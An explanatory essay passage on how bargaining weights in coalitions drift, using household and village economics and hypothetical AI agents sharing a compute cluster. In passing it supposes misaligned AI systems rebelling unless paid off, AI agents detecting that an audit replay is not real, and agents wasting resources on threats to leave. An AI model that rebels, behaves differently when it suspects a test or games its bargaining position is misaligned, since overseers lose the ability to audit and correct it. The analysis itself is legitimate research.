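A and B could prevent this by fixing their percentages in advance, but this would leave them worse off. Jensen and Nielsen studied investors who must hold one common portfolio and divide the proceeds in fixed proportions, as members of many pension schemes do. When the investors' attitudes to risk differed enough, the loss was often equivalent to 10–20% of their starting wealth, and sometimes more.

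Something similar may happen inside a single person. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers people who become millions of times richer. They would soon have enough of most things, so most of their resources would go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns. The essay argues that these might be altruistic, as optimists hope, but might just as well include a desire to own more and more galaxies as collector's items. It estimates that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

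### A member that is easily satisfied

Some agents might care little about wealth beyond a small amount. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to approximate the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth. Utility rises quickly at first, then levels off just below 1. If α is 0.01 per dollar, the agent would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. The aim is to make misaligned systems cheap to pay off, so they have little reason to rebel.

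Suppose A has this kind of utility over machines, with α equal to 1 per machine, while B's utility is linear and reaches 1 when B has the whole cluster. With equal weights, A gets 4.6 machines and a utility of 0.99. If A's weight falls to a tenth of B's, A still gets 2.3 machines and a utility of 0.90, so its utility falls only slightly even though it has lost most of its influence. But if A's weight falls to a hundredth of B's, A gets no machines.

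Developers may be able to train this trait into models. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a constitution describing this type of risk aversion and trained models to follow it. The models never saw the benchmark's decision format in training, yet they were competitive with models trained directly on it, and on two of the four models tested the method generalised better to unfamiliar cases. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests making use of desires that arise by accident and take little to satisfy, since satisfying one might free an AI to concentrate on being helpful.

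Current models, however, mostly look closer to linear. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of between 5 and 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which is perfectly risk-neutral on the researchers' scale. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other recent models, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

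Putting GPT-4.1's answer into the formula for constant relative risk aversion gives an s of about 0.3. Two agents with this s and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would split a cluster 99 to 1, and the newer models would split it even more unevenly.

That calculation is only weak evidence, though, because Mikaelson and colleagues did not separate a model's dislike of risk from the falling value of extra tokens. Choices over 20 tokens may also be a poor guide to choices over data centres. For example, one hypothetical agent in Forethought's paper on risk aversion is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, but a 51% chance of about $3.9 million would be enough to stop it from gambling on taking over the universe at even odds.

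*Utility Engineering* (2025) fits logarithmic curves to language models' preferences over quantities of goods, including human lives. If those curves were right, shares would equal weights. But the researchers chose the logarithmic shape before fitting it, so the fits aren't independent evidence that s is 1.

### Goods that serve two members at once

Every machine so far has served either A or B. Suppose the cluster could also run a simulation of how heat damages proteins in crops, and each machine running it gave each agent 90% of the value that agent would get from a machine on its own project. Even if both agents' utilities are linear, the coalition should put all 100 machines on the joint simulation as long as A's weight is between 0.1 and 0.9. Even a large shift in power within that range would not change the allocation. Just past 0.9, all 100 machines would go to A's own project and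 B would get nothing.

If the joint simulation were worth only 60% to each agent, the safe range would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.6, and at 50% or less there would be no safe range.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "hybrid goods" for things that people with different moral views all value. For example, hedonists, who care only about bliss, could agree with people who care mainly about wisdom to create beings that are both blissful and wise. Groups can also gain by trading if they want different resources. If most people want a pleasant common-sense utopia and a minority wants to maximise total wellbeing, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups that differ in patience or attitude to risk have further reasons to trade.

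They expect much smaller gains from trade between views that are linear in resources and don't discount the future. The best use of a galaxy is probably very specific on each view, so a compromise, such as a joint simulation worth 10% to each agent, would score badly on both. People whose views look alike may even have less to trade. In their example, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, and each has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. For linear views like these, it becomes crucial how much each side controls before any trade.

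The timing of a deal matters too. Someone who badly wants a few goods and has a mild, linear desire for more of everything else is easy to satisfy today. Once that person is very rich, only the linear desire is left to satisfy, and a deal made then would have to meet it.

Shared goods can also make power matter less among people who live together. In *The Economics of the Family*, Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) model a couple with logarithmic utilities who spend money on private goods and on things they share, such as raising their children. The fraction of the budget that goes to a shared good is the average of what each partner would choose, weighted by their power. If one would spend 30% on it and the other 10%, the couple spends 20% with equal weights and 26% if the first partner's weight rises to 0.8. If both would spend 20%, the couple spends 20% on it whatever the weights are.

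Giving mothers more power increases spending on children only if mothers want to spend more of each additional dollar on them than fathers do, so knowing that mothers love their children isn't enough to predict the effect. In some places the effect seems to be large. The textbook cites Esther Duflo's 2003 study of old-age benefits in South Africa, where the effect on granddaughters' health differed drastically depending on whether a grandmother or a grandfather received the money.

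### Threats that someone carries out

The case for trade assumes that members offer each other benefits. In Nash's theory, members can also gain by threatening harm, but they never have to carry out the threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about threats that are carried out. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or Alice carries out the threat.

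Even rare threats could make outcomes much worse by some agents' values. Suppose carried-out threats use up 1% of all resources, and Bob weighs a unit of harm as heavily as 100 units of good. For Bob, the harm would outweigh all the good that the other 99% could produce. This could happen even if he had most of the weight in the coalition, because somebody else controls the resources that do the damage. An agent who weighs harms and benefits about equally, and is nearly satisfied by a modest amount of good, would lose far less.

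MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that threats could destroy most of the value of trade, but this depends on how often threats are carried out, which nobody knows. They doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats. They also say that they haven't looked deeply into the subject and that little has been written publicly about it, partly because discussing threats might encourage them.

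### When one goal becomes cheaper

A coalition can also change its behaviour with no drift at all, as when faster software moved the cluster from 50–50 to 80–20 under equal weights. That result depended on the square root. If the software multiplies A's output per machine by k, the sharing formula becomes

x/y = (w1/w2)^(1/s) × k^((1−s)/s)

and the effect of k can go in either direction. The table gives A's machines out of 100, starting from an even split.

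| s | A's weight rises to 0.8 | A's software becomes four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 33 |
| 1 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 94 | 80 |
| 0 (linear) | 100 | 100 |

At s = 2, A loses machines when its software improves. With 33 machines, A can now do more than twice as much weather modelling as before, and the coalition gains more by giving any further machines to B. At s = 1, the lower value of extra output exactly offsets the increase in A's output per machine, so the split stays the same.

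With linear utility, a coalition can give all its resources to the less powerful agent if that agent's goal is easier to achieve. Suppose A has a weight of 0.3 and B has 0.7, and the whole cluster works for B. If machines working for A become four times as productive, each one adds 1.2 to the weighted sum, against 0.7 for a machine working for B, so the coalition moves the whole cluster to A. If two AI systems merge under fixed weights and one of their goals later becomes slightly easier to achieve than the other, their joint plan could ignore the harder one. They might not be able to choose weights that prevent this, because they can't know in advance which goal technology will make easier.

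### Telling drift from changed circumstances

We can't tell from the split of machines alone whether A's software improved or its weight rose, but other choices can help. Suppose s is 0.5 and the agents also share storage, which the new software doesn't affect. Storage should stay at 50–50 if the weights are fixed, but go to 80–20, like the machines, if A's weight has doubled.

Economists have developed more general tests for households, where they can usually see what a couple buys but not who gets it. A price change affects a couple's purchases directly, and may also affect them by altering the weights. A single agent with stable goals must satisfy a symmetry condition: if its budget changes to offset each price change, a small rise in the price of storage must change its purchases of machines by as much as an equal rise in the price of machines changes its purchases of storage. Chiappori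 and Meghir (2014), in *Intrahousehold Inequality*, explain that a household with constant weights acts like a single decision maker, so it should pass this test. If prices shift the weights, the household will usually fail.

Browning and Chiappori's *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998) applied the test to Canadian surveys of household spending. It rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. The couples' data fit the weaker conditions that hold when two people choose efficiently and their weights can move.

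A coalition can pass the symmetry test and still drift. If A's weight depends on its outside offers but not on prices, the coalition will pass at every level of A's power, even though it pursues different things at each level. To detect this drift, an observer needs something that affects power but not prices or tastes. Economists call this a distribution factor. Common examples for couples are divorce laws and the local ratio of men to women. For A, it could be an offer of machines elsewhere.

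Two distribution factors allow a further check. Each can affect purchases only through the weights, so the ratio of their effects must be the same for every good. For example, if a better outside offer moves twice as many machines to A as a larger reserve does, it should also move twice as much storage.

These methods fail in several situations. For example, *Collective and Unitary Models* (Browning, Chiappori and Lechene, 2004) points out that a wage can be both the price of someone's leisure and a source of power at home, and the two effects may then be impossible to separate. Cheaper chips would raise the same problem for A and B, since they would make A's project cheaper to expand and make it easier for A to leave.

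A second problem is that many events could change either power or tastes. If A's owner installs an update and the coalition then does more weather modelling, A may have become a better bargainer, or it may want something new. The coalition's purchases alone are consistent with either explanation. A factor that affects power may also have no effect over part of its range. Browning and colleagues give an example in which the weight stays at 0.5 across the middle half of a factor's range and changes only outside it, so an observer who saw only the middle half would wrongly conclude that the factor never matters.

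A shift in power can leave the total unchanged if both members would spend an extra dollar the same way. If both projects need machines and storage in the same proportions, the coalition will buy the same equipment whether A or B is in charge. An observer would have to check what the cluster was running to learn that all of it was now used for weather models.

In their textbook, Browning and colleagues describe changing a household's prices while holding its weights fixed as a thought experiment at best, but it might be possible with AI agents. An auditor who had kept copies of A and B from last year could give them last year's outside offers and reserves along with today's prices and software, and see how they divided the cluster. If they chose 80–20, the change in circumstances would be enough to explain the new split. The agents would have to treat the replay as a real negotiation, but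 a capable agent might notice that it wasn't one.

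## When a shift in power reopens the agreement

If A grows stronger after joining a coalition with B, whether it can get better terms depends on how far the two can bind themselves to the old ones. If A has promised never to ask for more and can't break the promise, the terms stay the same. But if A is free to leave, B may have to give A's goals more weight to keep it in the coalition.

### Three degrees of commitment

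Economists have studied this question most closely in marriages. Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues describe three regimes in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (2023). Under full commitment, a couple agree at the wedding on a plan for every contingency and keep to it, so their weights never change. Under limited commitment, they keep to the plan until one of them would be better off leaving, and then change it just enough for that person to stay. Under no commitment, they bargain again in every period, and the weights depend on how much bargaining power each has then.

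Even a strong agent can gain from being bound by an agreement. Suppose A and B own their machines separately. A has 80 of the 100 machines this year and 20 next year, B has the rest, and they keep alternating. As before, each agent's utility is the square root of the number of machines it uses. If each uses only its own, A gets 8.94 this year and 4.47 next year, or 13.4 in total. If they split all 100 evenly every year, A gets 7.07 each year, or 14.1 over the two years. B gains in the same way, because an extra machine adds more utility for whichever agent has fewer.

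The even split requires A to lend B 30 machines this year. Next year B will have 30 to lend in return, but it will also have a reason to keep them. Under full commitment B can't back out, so the weights stay equal. Under no commitment A would be foolish to lend anything, because B can offer only a promise this year.

Under limited commitment, either agent can leave and use only its own machines from then on. An agent stays only if it expects to do at least as well inside the coalition as outside, which economists call its participation constraint. When B has 80 machines, sharing evenly lowers its utility by 1.87 units that year and raises it by 2.60 the next. B will therefore share if its discount factor is at least 0.72. If both agents have a discount factor of 0.6, they can't sustain an even split, but they can still agree that whoever owns 80 machines will use about 67 of them. A's weight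 then alternates between 0.58 and 0.42. At a discount factor of 0.5 or less, they can't sustain any sharing arrangement.

Theloudis and colleagues point out that limited commitment still requires a lot of restraint. If A's outside offers improve but remain worse than its current deal, A doesn't try to reopen the terms, even though it would do better in a new bargain.

### The interval rule

Narayana Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996) showed that a single number can summarise everything that matters about such a group's past. In the terms used here, that number is A's weight. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) gave a simple rule for updating it.

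In each state of the world, A will stay in the coalition only if its weight is above some minimum, and B will stay only if A's weight is below some maximum. Any weight from the minimum to the maximum keeps the coalition together. When the state changes, the members keep the old weight if it lies within the new interval. Otherwise, they move it to the nearest end of that interval.

Suppose A's weight starts at 0.50 and the coalition goes through four periods. A has a good outside offer in the second period, and B has one in the fourth. The table shows A's weight under each regime, assuming that agents who bargain afresh always settle at the midpoint of the interval.

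| Period | Acceptable weights for A | Full commitment | Limited commitment | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.325 |

Under limited commitment, the first interval contains 0.50, so nothing changes. In the second period A would leave at any weight below 0.55, so its weight rises to 0.55 and no further. The third interval contains 0.55, so A keeps it even though its offer has gone. In the fourth period B would leave unless A's weight fell to 0.45. With square-root utilities and all 100 machines to divide, A gets 50, 60, 60 and then 40 machines. If the two bargained afresh each time, A would get 40, 81, 40 and then 19. (The comparison is a little artificial, because the intervals depend on what the members expect to happen later,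 and so on the regime itself.)

A keeps its extra 10 machines in the third period because they are part of what B gives A for staying in the agreement in the second. Each extra machine is worth less to A than the one before, so B gives up less by offering a few extra machines over a longer time than by offering a much larger share in the second period alone.

In 1993, Coate and Ravallion studied a version in which the weight instead returns to its starting point whenever possible. A's weight would then go from 0.50 to 0.55, back to 0.50, and then to 0.45. Ligon and colleagues show that members can help each other much less in this version, because they can't give something up now in exchange for better terms later.

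An efficient agreement would shift the weights as little as possible, but real coalitions may shift them further. *Household Sharing and Commitment* (Lise and Yamada, 2014) describes a variant in which a couple bargain from scratch as soon as one of them would rather leave. Under this rule, A's weight in the example would jump to 0.675 in the second period. B would find that unacceptable in the third, so they would bargain again and A's weight would settle at 0.45.

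### How long a temporary advantage lasts

The agents have the same goals and the same offers in the first and third periods, but A has 50 machines in the first and 60 in the third. Two coalitions with the same members in the same circumstances can therefore pursue different things if one of them once had to keep a member from leaving. An outsider couldn't work out the weights from their present circumstances alone.

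Under full commitment, the weights depend only on conditions when the coalition formed. Under no commitment, they also depend on current conditions, but not on past shocks. Under limited commitment, all three can affect the weights, as Theloudis and colleagues show. In their example, a cash payment to married women that starts after the wedding can't change a wife's weight under full commitment, but under limited commitment it can raise her weight for years if it makes leaving attractive enough.

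The effect of A's good offer isn't permanent, though. In the fourth period A's weight would have been 0.45 even without that offer. A's starting weight makes no difference by then either, since the second period raises the weight to at least 0.55 and the fourth lowers it to 0.45. As Ligon and colleagues put it, the members forget the past whenever one of them has to get better terms to stay. A founding bargain may therefore have no influence on a coalition that has been through a few crises.

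Some coalitions stop drifting. Suppose the fourth interval ran from 0.20 to 0.58 instead of to 0.45. All the intervals would then include the weights from 0.55 to 0.58. A's weight would rise to 0.55 in the second period and stay there even when the same states recurred. With the original intervals, no weight is acceptable in every state, so A's weight will keep moving as long as both agents get good offers from time to time.

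The intervals are wider when the parties are more patient. Ligon and colleagues consider two households that each have a 10% chance every year of losing half their income. If their discount factor is above 0.965, the weights eventually settle. If it is below 0.855, the households can't sustain any help at all. Between those values, the arrangement looks like a loan. A household that has a bad year alone gets help and then makes repayments until one of the households again has a bad year alone. If it is the same household as before, it gets as much help as the first time and its old debt is cancelled.

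The rule also applies to politics. In a model that Dixit, Grossman and Gul published in 2000, two parties take turns in power, and whichever is in office can divide a fixed prize as it likes. The model's main finding is that a party's share depends on its past support as well as its present strength. Ligon and colleagues show that this finding follows from their own result.

When a coalition has three or more members, the others each give up part of their share to keep one who might leave. Suppose A, B and C have 40, 30 and 30 machines, all three have the same kind of utility function, and C gets an offer that A and B can match only by giving it 44. A and B then divide the remaining 56 in their old proportions, 32 to 24. The ratio of A's weight to B's stays the same, but both weights fall relative to C's. A member that never gets a good offer will have its share shrink a little each time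 another member gets one, even though no one set out to weaken it.

### Three Indian villages

Poor farming villages are a good place to look for the interval rule, because families there help each other through bad years with gifts and informal loans that no court would enforce. If the weights in a village were fixed, each household would consume a steady share of the village's total consumption, however its own harvest turned out. Robert Townsend found in 1994 that this was roughly true in southern India, but that a household's own income still had some effect on its consumption.

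Ligon and colleagues tried to explain that difference using six years of records from the same villages, covering 34 households in Aurepalle, 36 in Shirapur and 36 in Kanzara. They started from each household's consumption in the first year and used later incomes to predict its later consumption under four models: no sharing, fixed weights, the interval rule, and the version without memory.

When a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed by about 28% as much in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara. Fixed weights would imply 0%, and no sharing would imply 100%. The interval rule, fitted to changes in consumption shares, predicted about 12.5% in Aurepalle and Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara. This is very close for Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the actual response in Aurepalle. Across the villages as a whole, income did not help explain the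 rule's remaining prediction errors.

The same fit predicted far too much inequality, with richer households consuming more than they actually did. When the economists fitted the rule to levels of consumption instead, it predicted inequality better but showed almost no response to income (about 0.03%). No single set of parameter values matched both inequality and the response to income. The level fit also gives only weak support for memory. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.734 with actual consumption in Aurepalle, against 0.731 for the version without memory, and the differences in correlation in the other two villages were 0.026 and 0.011.

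Savings are another difficulty. Recorded income in these villages was between 1.2 and 2.9 times recorded consumption, so either the records were poor or people were saving a lot. Ligon and colleagues left savings out and scaled incomes down to match consumption. But a family with a full grain store can manage on its own, which changes the terms on which it would stay in the agreement. The village data are good evidence that weights change, but weaker evidence of exactly how.

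### Child benefit in Britain

In the late 1970s the British government transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. This changed a typical family's total income much less than it changed who received the money. A family with a single goal would have kept spending as before, and so would a couple with full commitment who had married before the reform. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, used a national expenditure survey to compare household spending before and after the reform, and found that it shifted from men's clothing towards women's and children's.

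The study became standard evidence that power matters in families, but it had no control group. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, repeated the analysis and found that spending on women's clothing had also risen, relative to men's, among childless couples, who received no child benefit. Fashion or prices might have changed for everyone. Hotchkiss couldn't rule out either bargaining or a common purse. Later work on a wider range of goods found no similar shift among childless couples, so the disagreement may be partly due to the focus on clothing.

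A second British reform allowed a better comparison. Before 2003, low-income working families with children usually received a tax credit through the main earner's wages. The average award was about £81 a week, which was large compared with the £201 that main earners in these couples made. From April 2003, the government paid the part meant for children to the parent who mainly looked after them. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, used middle-income families as a control group because the change was less likely to affect them.

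Fisher found no effect on broad categories of spending but several modest shifts within them. Families spent more on toys, games and musical instruments, and less on gambling. Some of the strongest effects were on things the whole family used, with more money going to the home and less to holidays. It isn't clear whether the children were better off overall. Fisher thinks the pattern fits a model in which the parents don't cooperate fully and each pays for the shared goods they care about most. If so, these couples weren't on their Pareto frontier, and a change of weights only loosely describes what happened.

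### Wages and working hours

Couples may respond to a reform whether their commitment is limited or absent, so a response alone can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, researchers have to follow the same couples for several years and see whether old advantages still affect their decisions.

Maurizio Mazzocco took the first step in 2007 by testing full commitment on American consumption data. Under full commitment, a couple's weights are constant, so news after the wedding can change how much they have but not how they share it. Mazzocco found that news did affect the sharing and rejected full commitment. Other economists have since rejected it using inheritances in the United States and a pension reform in Japan.

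Lise and Yamada used an unusually detailed Japanese survey that began in 1993 with 1,500 women and later added more. It recorded how much their households spent on the wife, on the husband and on the family together, and how each partner used their time. On average, 6% of spending went to the wife alone and 15% to the husband alone. Lise and Yamada estimated weights of about 0.38 for the wife and 0.62 for the husband. Most of the differences between couples already existed when they married, and depended on the partners' relative earning prospects. Changes during marriage were rare and small.

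Weights did move when one partner's wage was far from what the couple could have expected. The estimated effect was 0.254 for large surprises and only 0.018 for those in the middle half of the range. Lise and Yamada conclude that partners insure each other against small changes and bargain again after large ones, which fits the interval rule. But the standard error on the smaller estimate is 0.234, so small surprises might matter just as much as large ones. The family's shared spending, which made up most of the budget, hardly responded to changes in the weights.

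Theloudis and colleagues ran the first test to separate all three regimes. They used 13,955 observations, from 1999 to 2019, of American married couples in which both partners worked, and looked at how many hours people worked after unexpected changes in wages. If an unexpected pay rise increases a wife's weight, she should be able to take more leisure while her husband works more, after allowing for the couple's income and wealth and for the incentive to work more at a higher hourly wage. Under no commitment, only current wages should have this effect, while under limited commitment a rise from several years ago should still have it.

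Past wage changes mattered in the predicted direction, so the tests rejected both full commitment and no commitment. This result was an average across couples who differed greatly. Many behaved as if they were fully committed, while other couples' weights changed a great deal.

Velilla, Theloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labour supply*, extended the work to 39,804 households in 15 European countries and used a stricter test. Earlier tests could support limited commitment only by ruling out the alternatives, but this one could also reject limited commitment itself if the effects had the wrong signs. They rejected both full and no commitment in 11 countries, although in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Spain at least one of the two rejections held only at the looser 10% level. In Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom they could reject neither.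 They did not reject limited commitment in any country, though Greece was borderline.

Failing to reject a regime is weak evidence for it, especially where the data are thin. When the no-commitment test also used the signs of current effects, it failed to reject no commitment in the Czech Republic and Hungary. Most of the European results also rest on wage changes from only one year back, a short time compared with the length of a marriage. When the economists added changes from two years back, they lost 60% of their observations. The results for seven countries still fitted limited commitment alone, but the tests now rejected all three regimes for Cyprus.

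The effects are small. In most of the countries that fit the pattern, a 10% change in someone's wage one year changes their hours the next year by no more than 1% through the shift in power. In Italy and Luxembourg, the effects are up to three times as large. A partner's wage should have the opposite effect, since one person's weight can rise only if the other's falls, but most of those estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The sample also includes only couples who stayed together, so it probably misses the largest shifts in power, where someone's outside option improved so much that no terms could keep them.

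### Power or taste

People's goals can change, so any of these results might reflect a change in what people want instead of a shift in power. A parent who starts receiving child benefit may begin to think differently about money, and someone who gets promoted may come to like work more.

The village results are the hardest to explain in this way, because a family's appetite would have to rise and fall with its own harvest. The clothing results are the easiest, because if women in general had become keener on clothes in the late 1970s, wives would have spent more on them with or without child benefit, which is why Hotchkiss's childless couples matter so much.

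The studies of wages fall somewhere between. People in these studies worked less after a pay rise, which counts against the idea that the rise made them enjoy work more. But their tastes may have changed in another way, since someone who has had a few good years may decide they have earned a rest. Clear evidence that their partners worked more would help rule this out. Theloudis and colleagues found such evidence in the United States, but the European data mostly don't show it. Lise and Yamada allowed tastes to vary with age, education and family size, but they had to assume that an unexpected wage change doesn't itself alter what people want.

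To rule out a change in preferences, researchers could freeze two AI models, give one a better outside offer, and see whether their joint plan changes.

### Would software agents follow the same rule?

The interval rule requires that the members can leave, that they expect to keep dealing with each other, and that at least one of them dislikes risk. They don't have to be human, but the last condition may be the least likely to hold for AI agents. As the previous section described, recent language models chose between gambles almost as if every extra token were worth the same. If A and B were like that, and patient, they would value 80 machines one year and 20 the next as much as 50 in both. They would have no reason to lend each other machines and little reason to prefer steady weights. They might still stay together for a project they both valued, but they would have less to lose by renegotiating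 every time.

Cooperation also depends on the coalition having no known end date. If A and B both know that it will end in December, the agent due to give something up that month has no reason to do so. The other can foresee this in November, so it has no reason to give anything up then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Ligon and colleagues note that families can avoid this problem because households continue through their children, and that it is enough for members to believe the arrangement may go on. An AI system whose owner has announced its retirement date may find cooperation harder to sustain than a farmer does.

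Households have other sources of stability that software agents may lack. Husbands and wives usually care about each other, and Lise and Yamada show how much this can reduce the effect of a shift in power. If each partner values the other's happiness half as much as their own, a power ratio of 4 to 1 produces effective weights of only 1.5 to 1. If they value it equally, power makes no difference. A and B have no interest in each other's projects, so a shift in power would have its full effect. Villagers who break an agreement may also have to face their neighbours. Ligon and colleagues' estimates of that penalty range from almost nothing to the equivalent of losing 21% of a household's consumption every year, depending on how they fitted the model, so it is unclear how much stability it adds.

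Without commitment, agents may also waste resources on improving their bargaining positions. Theloudis and colleagues note that couples may build up too much wealth because it strengthens one of them in later bargaining. The same could easily happen with A and B. If every improvement in A's fallback brings it better terms, A has a reason to spend resources on fallbacks it will never use. A and B might each rent spare machines and leave them idle, just as a threat to leave. Both would be poorer, and their weights might end up where they started.

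Software agents can deal with each other much faster than families do, but this helps them only if power changes hands just as fast. With a discount factor of 0.6 a year, A and B couldn't sustain an even split when the 80 machines changed owners annually. If the machines changed owners every day, the discount factor from one turn to the next would be 0.9986, above the 0.72 they need, and the weights could stay equal. But if A came to own 80 machines permanently, B would never have a surplus to lend back, so A wouldn't accept fewer than 80, however patient it was.

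## Drift that members agree to in advance

Under full commitment, the weights a couple gives each partner's preferences stay as agreed at marriage, provided both partners discount the future equally and agree on the probabilities of future events. If they differ on either point, the weights change over time under the best binding agreement, and both partners would sign it knowing this.

### Unequal patience

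Suppose A and B sign an unbreakable contract that commits their coalition to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities over all future periods. A's discount factor is 0.99 and B's is 0.95, so at signing, a unit of utility in period t has a weight of w1 × 0.99^t for A and w2 × 0.95^t for B. If w1 and w2 are equal, A has 89% of the total weight in period 50 and 98% in period 100. This shift would happen even if they never bargained again, though A may also get better terms at signing because it is more patient.

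B signs because it hardly cares about period 100. A unit of utility then is worth 0.6% as much to B as a unit today, but 37% as much to A, so both gain if B uses more machines early and A uses more later. Suppose each agent permanently owns 50 machines, and they can trade machine time between periods at market prices. Both have logarithmic utility, so each agent's share of the machines in use equals its weight in the coalition's values. Each also spends a fixed fraction of its wealth per period, 1% for A and 5% for B. Since they start with equal wealth, B initially uses five times as many machines as A.

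| Period | A's machines, equal starting weights | A's machines, starting weights set by trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 17 |
| 20 | 70 | 31 |
| 50 | 89 | 61 |
| 100 | 98 | 93 |

In both columns, A's weight relative to B's grows by 4.2% per period. With trade, A doesn't get back to 50 machines until period 39. A's number of machines also depends on the shape of the utility function. With square-root utility and equal starting weights, A would already have 98 machines in period 50.

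People can differ greatly in patience. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, cite a study that estimated individual discount rates at between 0 and 70% a year. A discount rate is roughly the percentage of its value that a benefit loses with each year of delay. Couples have a reason to differ because one partner can often expect to outlive the other. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) cite Canadian data suggesting that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he can.

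### A group that grows more patient

A coalition like this changes in its patience as well as its projects. Gollier and Zeckhauser studied a group that divides a given income efficiently in every period, and found that the group's discount rate is a weighted average of its members' rates. Members that tolerate ups and downs in their consumption more easily get more weight. If A and B have the same kind of utility function, their tolerance is proportional to the number of machines they use, so each agent's weight equals its share of the machines. With the starting weights that trade produces, the coalition discounts at about 4.4% per period at first and about 1.3% by period 100. It would turn down many long projects early on that it would accept later, although neither agent has become more patient.

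The group's rate falls in this way whenever members with constant but different rates tolerate fluctuations better as they get richer, an assumption economists usually consider realistic. The fall can be sudden. In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, two members have discount rates of 20% and 5% and utility that is close to linear (an s of 0.1 in the sharing formula). Under their formula, the group's rate stays above 19% for seven years and is below 6% by year 12. Nearly everything goes to the impatient member before the change and to the patient one after it. Recent language models also seemed close to linear in their choices over tokens, so a coalition of such models might switch quickly from one project to another after years without visible change.

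With many members, influence passes from the less patient to the more patient. Gollier and Zeckhauser work out a case with a continuous spread of discount rates averaging 5%, in which the group's rate starts at 7.5%. Each member's share grows while its own rate is below the group's. The share of any member with a rate above 7.5% therefore shrinks from the start. A member with a rate of 5% has its largest share in year 20, and one with a rate of 3% has its largest share in year 60.

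The same thing happens when the group also decides how much to consume and invest. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, modelled a group that lives off a shared resource, such as a stock of capital. If the resource can sustain a steady income, all consumption goes to the most patient member in the long run.

### Why fixed weights make plans go stale

If A and B keep things simple by using the same weights for every decision, they may make plans that they later abandon. Jackson and Yariv give the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. The couple choose whatever gives the larger sum of their utilities. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 20 with 19.5 and take the 10 today. If both options are a day further off, they compare 13 with 13.35 and plan to wait for the 15. When the day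 comes, they compare 20 with 19.5 again and take the 10 instead.

Jackson and Yariv proved that this problem is general. If members differ in patience, any collective utility function that respects their unanimous preferences must either be time-inconsistent or follow one member's preferences alone. Voting doesn't solve the problem, because votes over a rich enough set of plans can cycle, with plan A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

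Going back on plans can cause severe losses. Pitis gives the example of an agent with two goals, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working for ever is worth 3.00, playing for ever is worth 1.00, and playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. The last option is the best available, so the agent plays today. Tomorrow it faces the same options with the same values, so it plays again, and it ends up playing for ever.

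Pitis fixes this by multiplying each goal's weight by its discount factor after every step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work. It needs to remember only one extra number for each goal. Constantine and Patience can do the same. If his weight falls to 0.5 and hers to 0.8 overnight, waiting is worth 13.35 in the morning and not waiting is worth 13, the same values as when they made the plan, so they wait.

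Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, explain why this doesn't contradict Jackson and Yariv's theorem. They distinguish time consistency from time invariance. A group is time-consistent if the plan it thinks best today is still the one it thinks best tomorrow. It is time-invariant if it ranks future options in the same way whatever the date. The two are easy to confuse because a single agent with a constant discount factor has both. A group that gives weight to members with different discount factors can have only one, and Jackson and Yariv had assumed time invariance without emphasising it. Millner and Heal proved that if such a group maximises a weighted sum, it is time-consistent only if each member's weight at time t is proportional to its starting weight times its discount factor to the power t, as the weights in A and B's contract are.

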